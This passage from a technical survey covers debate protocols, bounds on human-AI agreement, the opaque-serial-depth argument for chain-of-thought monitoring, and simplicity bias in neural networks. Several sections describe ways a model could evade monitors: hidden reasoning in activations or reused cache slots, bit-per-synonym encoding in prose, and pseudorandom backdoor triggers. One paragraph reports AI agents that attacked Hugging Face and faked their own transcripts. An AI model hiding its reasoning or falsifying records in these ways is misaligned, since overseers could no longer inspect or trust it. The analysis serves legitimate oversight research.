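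The theorem's requirements are demanding. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels, each of the two conditions can fail on at most one question in about 410,000. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover. For questions of n bits, the bound on its size is proportional to q × 2³ᑫ × n × d²/η², where η is the error allowed in the prover's average payoff. Each additional subclaim multiplies this by about eight, and η has to shrink as ρ and d grow. For ten subclaims per step and the same 95% guarantee, the formula gives more than 10²² operations per bit of the question, ignoring constant factors, even though the whole argument has only 100,000 smallest pieces. Each operation may include running the prover. This is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that for arguments of this size.

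There is also no known efficient way to build the estimator. The proof constructs it by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the true answers, which takes exponential time. The finished estimator is much smaller than that computation, but the theorem only shows that it exists, and ordinary training might not find it. UK AISI thinks exponential time is probably unavoidable and has asked researchers to prove this or find a counterexample.

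### Whether real arguments are stable

There is little direct evidence. UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater might first spell out what a question means and then offer many pieces of evidence, and a mistake in the first step would ruin everything after it. Every step also matters in a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the proof-checking language Lean for mathematical subclaims and saving debate for questions that depend on many uncertain observations. But questions may not divide that neatly, since even the honest arguments in the physics debates of 2020 were long chains of reasoning.

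Redundancy can make a chain of claims more stable. Suppose the chain has 100 claims, five people judge each one, and the majority decides. If each person errs independently 1% of the time, the conclusion will be wrong in about one in 1,000 cases. But people tend to share biases, and evidence that looks independent may come from one source. How to test for independence on a real topic is another of UK AISI's open problems.

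Experiments on debate have mostly measured whether judges reach the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before each debate to separate the debate's effect from what the judges already knew. Its result is a reason for caution about using weaker models in place of human judges, but it doesn't show how many flaws the arguments could have survived.

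Some knowledge may not be backed by an argument that others can check. Barnes and Christiano note that long experience can justify an expert's confidence even when the expert can't write down reasons that a layperson could verify step by step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes more from facts it has learned than from computation, and that a theory of debate should start from learning.

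### Simpler protocols and a matching limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and the prover loses at once if this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

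Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and the prover says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, so checking one of them at random finds an error with probability just over a quarter. If the prover says only 50 papers are sound and support the claim, a single wrong answer could reverse the conclusion, and the prover loses for relying on an argument that sensitive to error.

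With ρ = 4 and five levels, each debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 3,070 debates are enough to expose it with 95% probability. The full argument would have about 9.5 billion smallest claims. The critic doesn't need to know where the flaw is, and nobody has to construct a special estimator. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier theorem covers only an average over questions.

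Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions, so the dependence on stability is not specific to one protocol. The number of questions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ, even with an honest critic who sees the whole argument. For a single chain of 100 claims, this means on the order of 100 judgments, no better than checking every claim.

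The same condition appears when there is no second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one untrusted system can prove its answer to a checker if the answer would not change if a small fraction ε of the human judgments behind it were wrong. In one version, the checker needs roughly 1/ε judgments. The paper's other method drops this condition but requires the judgments to follow a low-degree polynomial, so it assumes that the judge is simple instead of the argument.

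### Agreement on many objectives

Debate takes the judge's standards as given. Nayebi (2025, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*) asks how much humans and AI systems have to communicate before they agree on what is desirable. In this model, N agents consider M objectives, each of which scores every possible state of a task between 0 and 1. The agents may start with different beliefs about the state, and they exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε.

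In the worst case, this takes a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε), even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For two agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of about 0.001, the bound is 40,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, or about the size of a short text file. It becomes an obstacle only when the number of objectives is enormous. If every state of a task described by 300 bits needed its own objective, the agents would have to exchange more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

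The number of states can be a problem even with a single objective. In Nayebi's protocol for two agents, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of states, which doubles with each additional bit in the task's description. The version for agents with limited computing power and noisy messages performs exponentially worse. An older result by Scott Aaronson removes the dependence on the number of states if the agents start with the same beliefs, but people and AI systems are unlikely to do so.

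Restricting the objectives avoids the first obstacle. A coding assistant may need to agree with its users on little more than whether the code works, is readable and leaves other files alone. Objectives that largely follow from one another might also need far less communication than the worst case. The bound is therefore an argument against trying to settle each thing people value separately, but it does not rule out agreement on a short list of objectives. Shortening the list does not reduce the number of states, though, so agreeing about rare situations could still take a lot of communication.

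### When the question is unstable

In the original form of debate, the judge may accept an obfuscated argument on an unstable question after finding nothing wrong with the steps that were checked, so the failure goes unnoticed. Prover-estimator debate should reject the argument. An honest prover with stable arguments gets at least a known minimum payoff (1/4,096 in the example with ρ = 4 and five levels), so a developer who sees a lower average payoff can tell that training has not succeeded. But this works only if the estimator plays close to its best reply. Against a poorly trained estimator, a dishonest prover could get the same payoff as an honest one.

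Even a correct warning applies only to the average, and we can't tell from a low payoff on one question whether the answer was false or just hard to support. UK AISI points out that current theorems offer no guarantee for questions that have no perfect answer, and that in those cases "the debate could output anything".

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the critic openly calculates instability before the debate continues, which makes it much easier to notice. The calculation assumes that everyone has correctly agreed on how the subclaims determine the conclusion. If all 99 papers studied adults but the question was about children, every paper could be sound and the vote could be 99 to 0. The sensitivity check would pass, and no choice of paper would expose the mistake.

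## The argument that long reasoning must appear in text

Many language models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs of planned misbehaviour. This helps only if the text contains the reasoning that matters. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, for hard enough tasks, some of that reasoning has to appear in the text because of the way transformers work.

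A transformer writes one token, a word or word fragment, at a time. For each token it makes one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed, at the current position and all earlier ones, but nothing from higher layers. The top layer's output can therefore reach the bottom of the stack only through the token the model picks, which enters there in the next pass. In a model with 60 layers, a computation that needs 6,000 layers in a row has to go through written tokens at least 99 times.

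A token can carry much less information than the activations passed between a model's layers. Google's open Gemma 3 models choose among 262,144 tokens, so each choice carries at most 18 bits. In the largest of these models, each layer passes on 5,376 numbers per position.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that need to write out their reasoning and models that do so only by habit. A model that writes only by habit could stop in order to hide its reasoning, but on a long enough problem it would need the text. They add that models learn from human writing and so, by default, use words roughly as people do.

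To get a guarantee from this argument, one has to assume that dangerous acts require long serial reasoning and that a single pass is shallow. Korbak and colleagues think the first assumption is likely to hold for acts that involve planning and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, but they leave the general question open. The second is a simplicity assumption about the function the model computes between one token and the next. The model as a whole can be arbitrarily complicated, provided it writes enough.

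### Transformers as shallow circuits

Complexity theory defines classes of problems that shallow circuits can solve. A problem is in the class AC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it for inputs of every length, with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. The class TC⁰ also allows gates that count, such as one that outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

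Circuits with counting gates can compute the parity of long strings, which AC⁰ circuits cannot do. To find whether the number of ones among eight bits is odd or even, eight counting gates first check whether at least one bit is 1, at least two, and so on up to eight. The circuit then reverses the results of the second, fourth, sixth and eighth gates. Five of the eight results are now 1 if the number of ones is odd, and four if it is even, so one more counting gate finds the answer by checking whether at least five are 1. The same three steps work for a string of any length.

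*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass stays within TC⁰ if the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended this to much higher precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a tighter bound, AC⁰, for numbers with a fixed number of bits, which is what real hardware uses.

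A transformer of this last kind cannot compute the parity of a long string in one pass, but it can write down the running parity after each bit. More generally, Li and colleagues show that T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model still cannot compute anything outside AC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds little gain from a logarithmic number of steps and more from a linear number. In experiments on tasks thought to be inherently serial, such as composing a long list of permutations, fairly shallow transformers succeeded with written steps, while transformers without them needed great depth or failed.

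Some of these limits depend on unproved conjectures. For instance, a single pass cannot evaluate every long formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The limits also describe what happens as inputs grow while the number of layers stays fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a real transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short, so a claim about a particular model requires a numerical bound.

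### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure called opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat everything a model does on a prompt as one large circuit and mark some points in it as readable, normally the input and output tokens. For each readable point, they consider the minimum depth of a circuit that could compute it from the other readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these minimum depths. Each gate can either combine two numbers, such as by adding them, multiplying them or taking their maximum, or apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a huge lookup table would make every function look shallow.

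Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound. The algorithm for computing a bound works backwards from a readable point until it reaches other readable points, adding the depth of each operation to that of the deepest path leading into it. A sum of n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up, because pairs can be added at the same time.

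Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which costs 2.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the results in two rounds (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which costs 4.
3. The output multiplies and adds but has no ReLU, which costs 3.

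The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same accounting gives these bounds for Gemma 3 at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Bound worked out by hand | Bound from the automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the bound. Four layers attend to the whole text and add 181 each, and the input and output stages add 48. The calculator's figures are almost 30% higher because it misses some shortcuts, but it takes seconds instead of hours. Overestimates are the safe kind of error here because any computation longer than the bound still has to use a token.

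Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The model had about as many active weights as Gemma 3 12B and a depth of 4,096. They conclude that such models are probably shallower, but the one they tested had 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which accounts for much of the difference in depth.

### What counts as readable

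The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that largely to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training starts. Tokens count as readable if three conditions hold:

- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, including code and images.
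- Nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or raw activations.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

The rule also forbids training signals from flowing backwards through the tokens the way they flow through the layers within a pass. It allows ordinary further training, even if that turns the writing into gibberish.

The two papers differ on models that pass on a weighted mixture of possible tokens instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues lean towards calling these mixtures readable, since they are built from ordinary tokens and only a few lines of reasoning seem to matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues do not accept them, because such mixtures did not appear in the text the model learned from. If the model takes 1,000 steps this way, its depth is 1,000 times as large by the second view as by the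 first.

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d (the count of numbers passed on per position) and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Each layer computes four sums with roughly d terms, one after another, and a sum over the tokens of the text. The 17 covers the rest.

For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and length are 13 and 17. Each layer has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the whole pass has a depth of 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240, and doubling the length of the text adds 60. If the model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth doubles to 10,320. If it takes 1,000 reasoning steps by feeding its activations back into the first layer without writing anything, the depth is 5,160,000.

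These numbers are not comparable to the earlier ones for Gemma. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can often replace several. They also cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates instead of requiring polynomial size. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, compared with the earlier figure of 4,490. Their formula gives about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 11,662. A developer who switched from one paper's method to the other could report a large fall in depth without changing the model.

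### Existing models and proposed ones

Depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. The standard advice is to increase that number as the square root of training compute, so depth grows roughly as the eighth root of compute. If compute keeps rising fivefold a year, depth rises by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model exceeded twice that.

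Two open models are unusually deep for their number of layers. One is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which runs a loop of normalisation steps twice in each of its 61 layers. Each loop adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. A loop handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can hardly contain hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure. They also report that the longest path is only 25% shorter without these steps, which is hard to reconcile with the 12,200 unless another path is nearly as long.

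The paper treats Kimi-K3 as a more serious challenge to the argument because some of its layers carry a running summary from token to token. If each update had to wait for the last, depth would grow with the length of the text. But the form of the updates lets parallel hardware combine them in far fewer rounds. Because depth is a property of the function, the increase is moderate even when a computer runs the updates one at a time.

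Other designs remove the bound. In a general recurrent network, where no such shortcut exists, an opaque path can run along the whole text, so the depth is proportional to L + T instead of L, where T is the number of tokens. In latent reasoning, as in the 1,000-step example and Meta's COCONUT method, the model feeds its activations back in place of tokens. If a model can store activations in a permanent memory, read them later and write new ones, neither its size nor the length of one text limits the depth. Agents that exchange activations can also form long opaque chains. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* therefore asks companies to disclose such channels as well as depth.

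Looped transformers, which repeat some or all of their layers before producing each token, fall in between. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an overview from September 2026, the small research model Huginn can run 64 loops, but Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion weights, uses two. Running 32 layers twice gives no more depth than running 64 layers once. But a developer may be able to raise the number of loops after training, so a looped model may later run deeper than reported at release.

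Looping can also break the argument through the model's cache. Transformers cache intermediate results, called keys and values, so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. MBaert, in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026), noticed that some looped designs save memory by reusing cache slots. Suppose each token gets ten loops but the cache has room for only five. The sixth loop then overwrites the results of the first, and the next token's first loop reads what the previous token's sixth loop stored. Information therefore moves from a late stage back to an early one without passing through a written token. Each token adds about five loops to the path, so a text of 1,000 tokens could hide a chain of about 5,000 loops, and the tokens themselves could be filler.

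Sheffield and colleagues accept the point and say that the depth of such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The objection does not affect ordinary transformers, but it means that a depth figure is reassuring only if it covers a whole text rather than a single token. MBaert says OpenAI left unclear which of these it meant when it put the depth of GPT-6 Astra within a factor of two of GPT-4's. One reader replied that other statements from OpenAI appear to rule out recurrence.

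Anyone who knows a model's architecture can see when this argument fails, but a reader can't tell from the text alone. A model that reasons in its activations can still write a fluent, harmless chain of thought.

### Shallow does not mean learnable

A bound on depth limits how many steps can happen in sequence but does little to limit how many can happen at once. Picking the best of a million candidate plans takes only 20 rounds of pairwise comparison if the network is wide enough to hold them all. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of several of the debate theorems, reports in the overview that circuit-complexity experts he consulted think a depth bound has to be "*very low*" to be of much use. He calls a bound in the hundreds fake. By contrast, Fabien Roger of Anthropic set the threshold for models that rely mainly on text at 100,000 serial operations. No theorem establishes which view is closer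 to correct for the tasks that matter.

A shallow pass also doesn't have to be simple in the senses that other oversight methods need. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random bits, even if it chooses the inputs. Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, built such functions inside TC⁰, assuming that factoring or a related problem is hard. Transformers stay within TC⁰, and *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers can also compute everything in it, given logarithmic precision and enough contentless filler tokens.

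So an auditor who knows only that a model's passes are in TC⁰ has no realistic way to learn them from examples. Efficient trigger detectors that rely on learning the model's class would lack the learning algorithm they need. An attacker could also make a model misbehave only when the first 40 bits of a pseudorandom function's output are all zero, which happens for about one in a trillion inputs and follows no pattern that queries could reveal.

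This argument rules out learning by queries, but not every kind of inspection, since the key would be somewhere in the weights. Ordinary training also could not learn a given pseudorandom function from examples, because it is itself an efficient way of learning from them. Someone would have to build the function in, or the model would have to develop one of its own.

AC⁰ is a tighter bound. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved in 1993 that on uniformly random inputs, functions in AC⁰ have almost all of their Fourier weight on products of relatively few bits, so the low-degree algorithm can learn them in slightly more than polynomial time. But the number of bits in those products can be as high as roughly the logarithm of the number of gates, raised to a power one less than the depth. For a trillion gates and a depth of only 10, that is about 40⁹, or 260 trillion bits. A text of 131,072 tokens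 has fewer than three million bits, so the theorem puts no limit on the degree of a real model.

### Written does not mean legible

Even when reasoning has to pass through text, the circuit argument does not constrain how the text encodes it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could give tokens its own meanings. It could also hide a message in ordinary prose, for example by choosing between two synonyms in each sentence to encode one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory do this undetectably. At 18 bits per token, a chain of 1,000 tokens could hold up to 18,000 bits, and the depth bound is the same whether the tokens state a plan in plain English or in code.

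The case for legibility is therefore empirical. Models start out imitating people, and later training has so far not moved them far from that. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing in particular to keep their reasoning legible, and Korbak and colleagues worry that much more of it could make the reasoning less legible. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training a model to give safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe. The model may generalize from its answers to its reasoning, and because safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, the training rewards that reasoning too.

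One test for a hidden code is to rewrite the chain of thought in other words and let the model continue from the new version. If it still solves the problem, it was probably not relying on a code. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the rewriting has to be frequent, because a model could otherwise reason in code for a while and then state the result plainly. Even frequent rewriting could miss a model that uses a code only on rare, important occasions.

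*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the needed reasoning the text includes. The bounded-depth argument only partly addresses missing information, and it doesn't address the other two failures. It implies that some of a long computation appears in the text, but the incriminating part may be short enough for the model to compute between two tokens without writing it down.

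It is uncertain how little hidden reasoning a model would need to escape. The September overview lowered its estimate after a 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and tampered with their own transcripts. A model only needs enough hidden reasoning to work out how to fake the record of a tool it is using. It can then do the rest of its thinking inside the faked calls, instead of planning the whole escape in one pass.

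## Experiments on whether small networks learn simple functions

The circuit theorems limit what a network can compute in one pass, but they don't determine which of the functions within that limit training will find. When inputs are very short, researchers can examine the whole function. A network that reads 7 bits and outputs one bit has only 128 possible inputs, so its function can be written as a list of 128 output bits. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such lists.

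### Random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights up to ten billion times for a ReLU network with 7 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and recorded which function the network computed each time. The network can express almost every function of 7 bits. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The team estimated that the probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can only reveal about the top ten of these orders.

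The common functions had short descriptions. No program can compute the exact description length of every string, so the team estimated it with Lempel–Ziv complexity, the number of distinct patterns a compression program has to store as it reads the 128 outputs in a fixed order. This number is very low for a list of zeros and high for a list of coin tosses. The results fitted a theoretical upper limit on a function's probability, 2^(−aK+b), where K is the function's complexity and a and b are constants. Under this limit, complex functions have to be rare, but simple ones can be rare too.

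This correlation alone does not show that the bias makes trained networks predict well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested that by altering the bias. They used ten-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU, because larger random starting weights weaken the bias in tanh networks but barely affect it in ReLU networks. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random predicts no better than chance. Networks with small starting weights predicted simple functions well, and networks with large ones did much worse. Both did badly on very complex functions.

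The second kind of network was still strongly biased toward simple functions, with its simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But this bias didn't offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With small starting weights, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

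The same arithmetic suggests that even this stronger bias does little to rule out a trigger. Adding one exception to a simple rule on n-bit inputs lengthens the description by about n bits, because it must specify which input is the exception. If probability halves with each bit, a function with a particular exception is about 2ⁿ times less likely than the rule without any. But any of the 2ⁿ inputs could be the exception, so the functions with one exception are together about as likely as the rule without any, to within a constant factor. This is a rough calculation from an idealised law, and real training may behave differently. Training examples rule out exceptions only at the inputs they contain.

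### Sensitivity to single bits

Work on transformers mostly uses a different measure, average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that change the output when flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. It is 20 for the parity of 20 bits but only about 0.00004 for a 20-bit function that is constant except at one input, so low average sensitivity is no evidence that a trigger is absent.

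Average sensitivity approximately limits the Fourier degree. For outputs of ±1, it equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, each multiplied by its degree (the number of input bits in its product). If the average sensitivity is s, the squared coefficients of degree k or more add up to at most s/k. The low-degree learning theorem in Zhao needs this kind of bound, but the numbers are discouraging. For 100-bit inputs and an average sensitivity of 1, the squared coefficients of degree 11 or more make up at most 1/11 of the total. The algorithm would have to estimate about 19 trillion coefficients of lower degree, and the theorem would still allow it to be wrong on 18% of inputs.

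*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. It measured sensitivity, which is how often flipping one bit of the input changes the output. For a typical random function, this happens half the time. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers were far less sensitive than either random functions or LSTMs. With the starting weights developers normally use, both designs had low sensitivity, and the gap between them was smaller.

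The team then trained both designs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random binary labels. Both learned all the labels and became more sensitive as they did, but the transformers ended up less sensitive than the LSTMs. In another test, the correct label depended on only a few bits, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The transformers recovered the underlying rule almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the errors and predicted poorly.

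Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation. A transformer can represent parity, but on long inputs it needs such exact weights that a tiny random change ruins the result. Weights that compute less sensitive functions can tolerate larger changes, and training tends to find such weights. To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, labelled by a random function. The networks' outputs on the remaining inputs made the whole function less sensitive than the original. The effect was stronger with fewer training examples.

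Transformers can learn sensitive functions despite a bias against them. Hahn and Rofin report 39 training runs in which a transformer learned the parity of 25 bits. The error fell suddenly as the weights reached a fragile solution. The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the running parity, because each step then depends on only two bits. Transformers learned this version for strings of around 300 bits.

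*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when inputs are long enough, almost every transformer with random weights has some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The guaranteed number of these inputs is large but a tiny share of all inputs. For a transformer with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, it is about N⁵⁹ for strings of N bits. If the theorem already applied at 1,000 bits, that would be about 10¹⁷⁷ strings out of 10³⁰¹.

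The theorem also implies that a random transformer almost surely fails at the very simple task of copying the first bit of a sufficiently long string. Kövér and colleagues nevertheless trained transformers to do this reliably at moderate lengths. The low-sensitivity bias persisted after training in their experiments, but the copying example shows that a theorem about very long inputs may be of little use for predicting how a trained network behaves on inputs of ordinary length.

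Experiments on real data give similar evidence. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) randomly changed parts of the input and found that transformers reacted less than four other designs across image and language tasks. Lower sensitivity was associated with greater robustness. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has notable drawbacks as a measure of simplicity and proposes noise stability instead, so researchers have not settled on which measure to use.

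The bias can also produce wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 1 only when three bits are all 1, but the network sees a copy in which each bit has a 25% chance of being flipped. Even when the copy reads 111, the true bits are all 1 only 42% of the time, so the best guess from the copy is always 0. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy inputs can learn a simpler function of this kind instead of the true one. Across 3,200 random functions of a few bits, the transformers tended to do worse the more the noise favoured a less sensitive function. An auditor could therefore correctly find that such a network is simple, even though it gets the important exceptions wrong.

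### Modular addition

Networks that learn modular addition are simple in a different sense. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 + 20 = 7. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned this task and found roughly the following procedure:

1. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, for a few values of the frequency k.
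2. It combines the sines and cosines for a and b into those for a + b, using the identities taught in school trigonometry.
3. It scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies. Every term equals 1 when c is right.

With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer. Using several frequencies separates the right answer from wrong ones better, because an answer that is nearly right at one frequency is usually far off at another. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies.

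The network's function is therefore sparse when written in terms of waves around a circle rather than parities of bits. It is also very sensitive, since adding 1 to either number always changes the answer, so someone who expected networks to favor low-sensitivity functions would not have predicted this solution. Anyone can check for exceptions by trying all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the regular structure also helps researchers write compact proofs about such networks.

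### Evidence against a general rule

Networks can also learn data with no pattern. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10. Networks did not take much longer to memorise these labels than to learn the true ones. Random labels for the dataset's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits of information, so the resulting function almost certainly has no description shorter than that. The bias towards simple functions affects which function a network learns among those that fit its training data, but it does not keep the network from fitting complicated data. A network that can memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels can also memorise a few poisoned examples that someone slips into its training set.

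Not all networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks with two numerical inputs and plotted each network's function as a greyscale image. They measured the function's complexity by its Fourier frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. Almost all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

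In transformers, layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, favour simple functions. But multiplying activations by one another, as attention does, favours complex functions. An untrained GPT-2 produced relatively repetitive text, but replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the text more complex.

The preference carried over to trained networks. In one task, networks were given a list of whole numbers and had to decide whether the sum's remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4 was in the lower part of its range. Smaller divisors make the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training examples perfectly in all three versions, but they predicted new cases well only for the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three after the researchers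 tuned the scale of their activations. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. It could be trained in the ordinary way but was practically useless, which supports the view that learning requires some bias.

The best amount of simplicity bias depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) searched automatically for the activation function that gave the best predictions. For classifying small images, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant, and accuracy hardly changed. When the networks had to output the class as a number, irregular activation functions and more complex solutions worked better.

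The results on 16 tables of real-world data matter more for a tax authority. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees on these tables, and new activation functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change to one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. A supplier that wants accurate predictions from tax filings may therefore have a commercial reason to weaken the bias toward simple functions that an auditor relies on.

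### Longer training, rewards and size

Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when the network first made no training errors. Developers often train for much longer, and the effect seems to depend on the task. Networks that learn modular addition often memorise their training examples first and predict new cases correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Here, longer training replaces a lookup table with a simpler rule. Vasudeva and colleagues found that sensitivity can be used to measure progress during grokking. In 2025 experiments by Teney and colleagues, changing the activation function could eliminate the delay, so it is avoidable.

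The function a transformer learns from ordinary text becomes more complicated during training. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a text dataset that kept only the interactions among up to a chosen number of words or word fragments (tokens). They tested a transformer on these copies during training to see which interactions it had learned. Its predictions stopped improving on interactions among few tokens while it went on learning interactions among more tokens. A model that learns simple interactions first can still end up complicated.

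Reinforcement learning differs even more from these experiments, which used labelled examples or text. It rewards a model for the results of its own outputs, and the function that earns the highest reward may be one that random weights would almost never produce. The argument from random weights to trained ones rests on evidence that, among functions that fit the data, ordinary training picks each one about as often as random weights would produce it. That evidence may not extend to training on rewards.

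Size by itself may matter less. In *Neural Redshift*, wider layers had no effect on the complexity of random networks. Mingard and colleagues found that their small networks closely matched calculations for infinitely wide ones. But larger models also learn from more varied data. In the same experiments, as the training set grew, the trained networks concentrated around the complexity of the function they were learning. This suggests that a model that has learned law, medicine and programming from trillions of words should be about as complicated as those subjects require. The tendency to be no more complicated than the data require is meaningful, but it does not give an auditor a VC dimension or a Fourier degree to use in a theorem.

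### Training networks to be sparse

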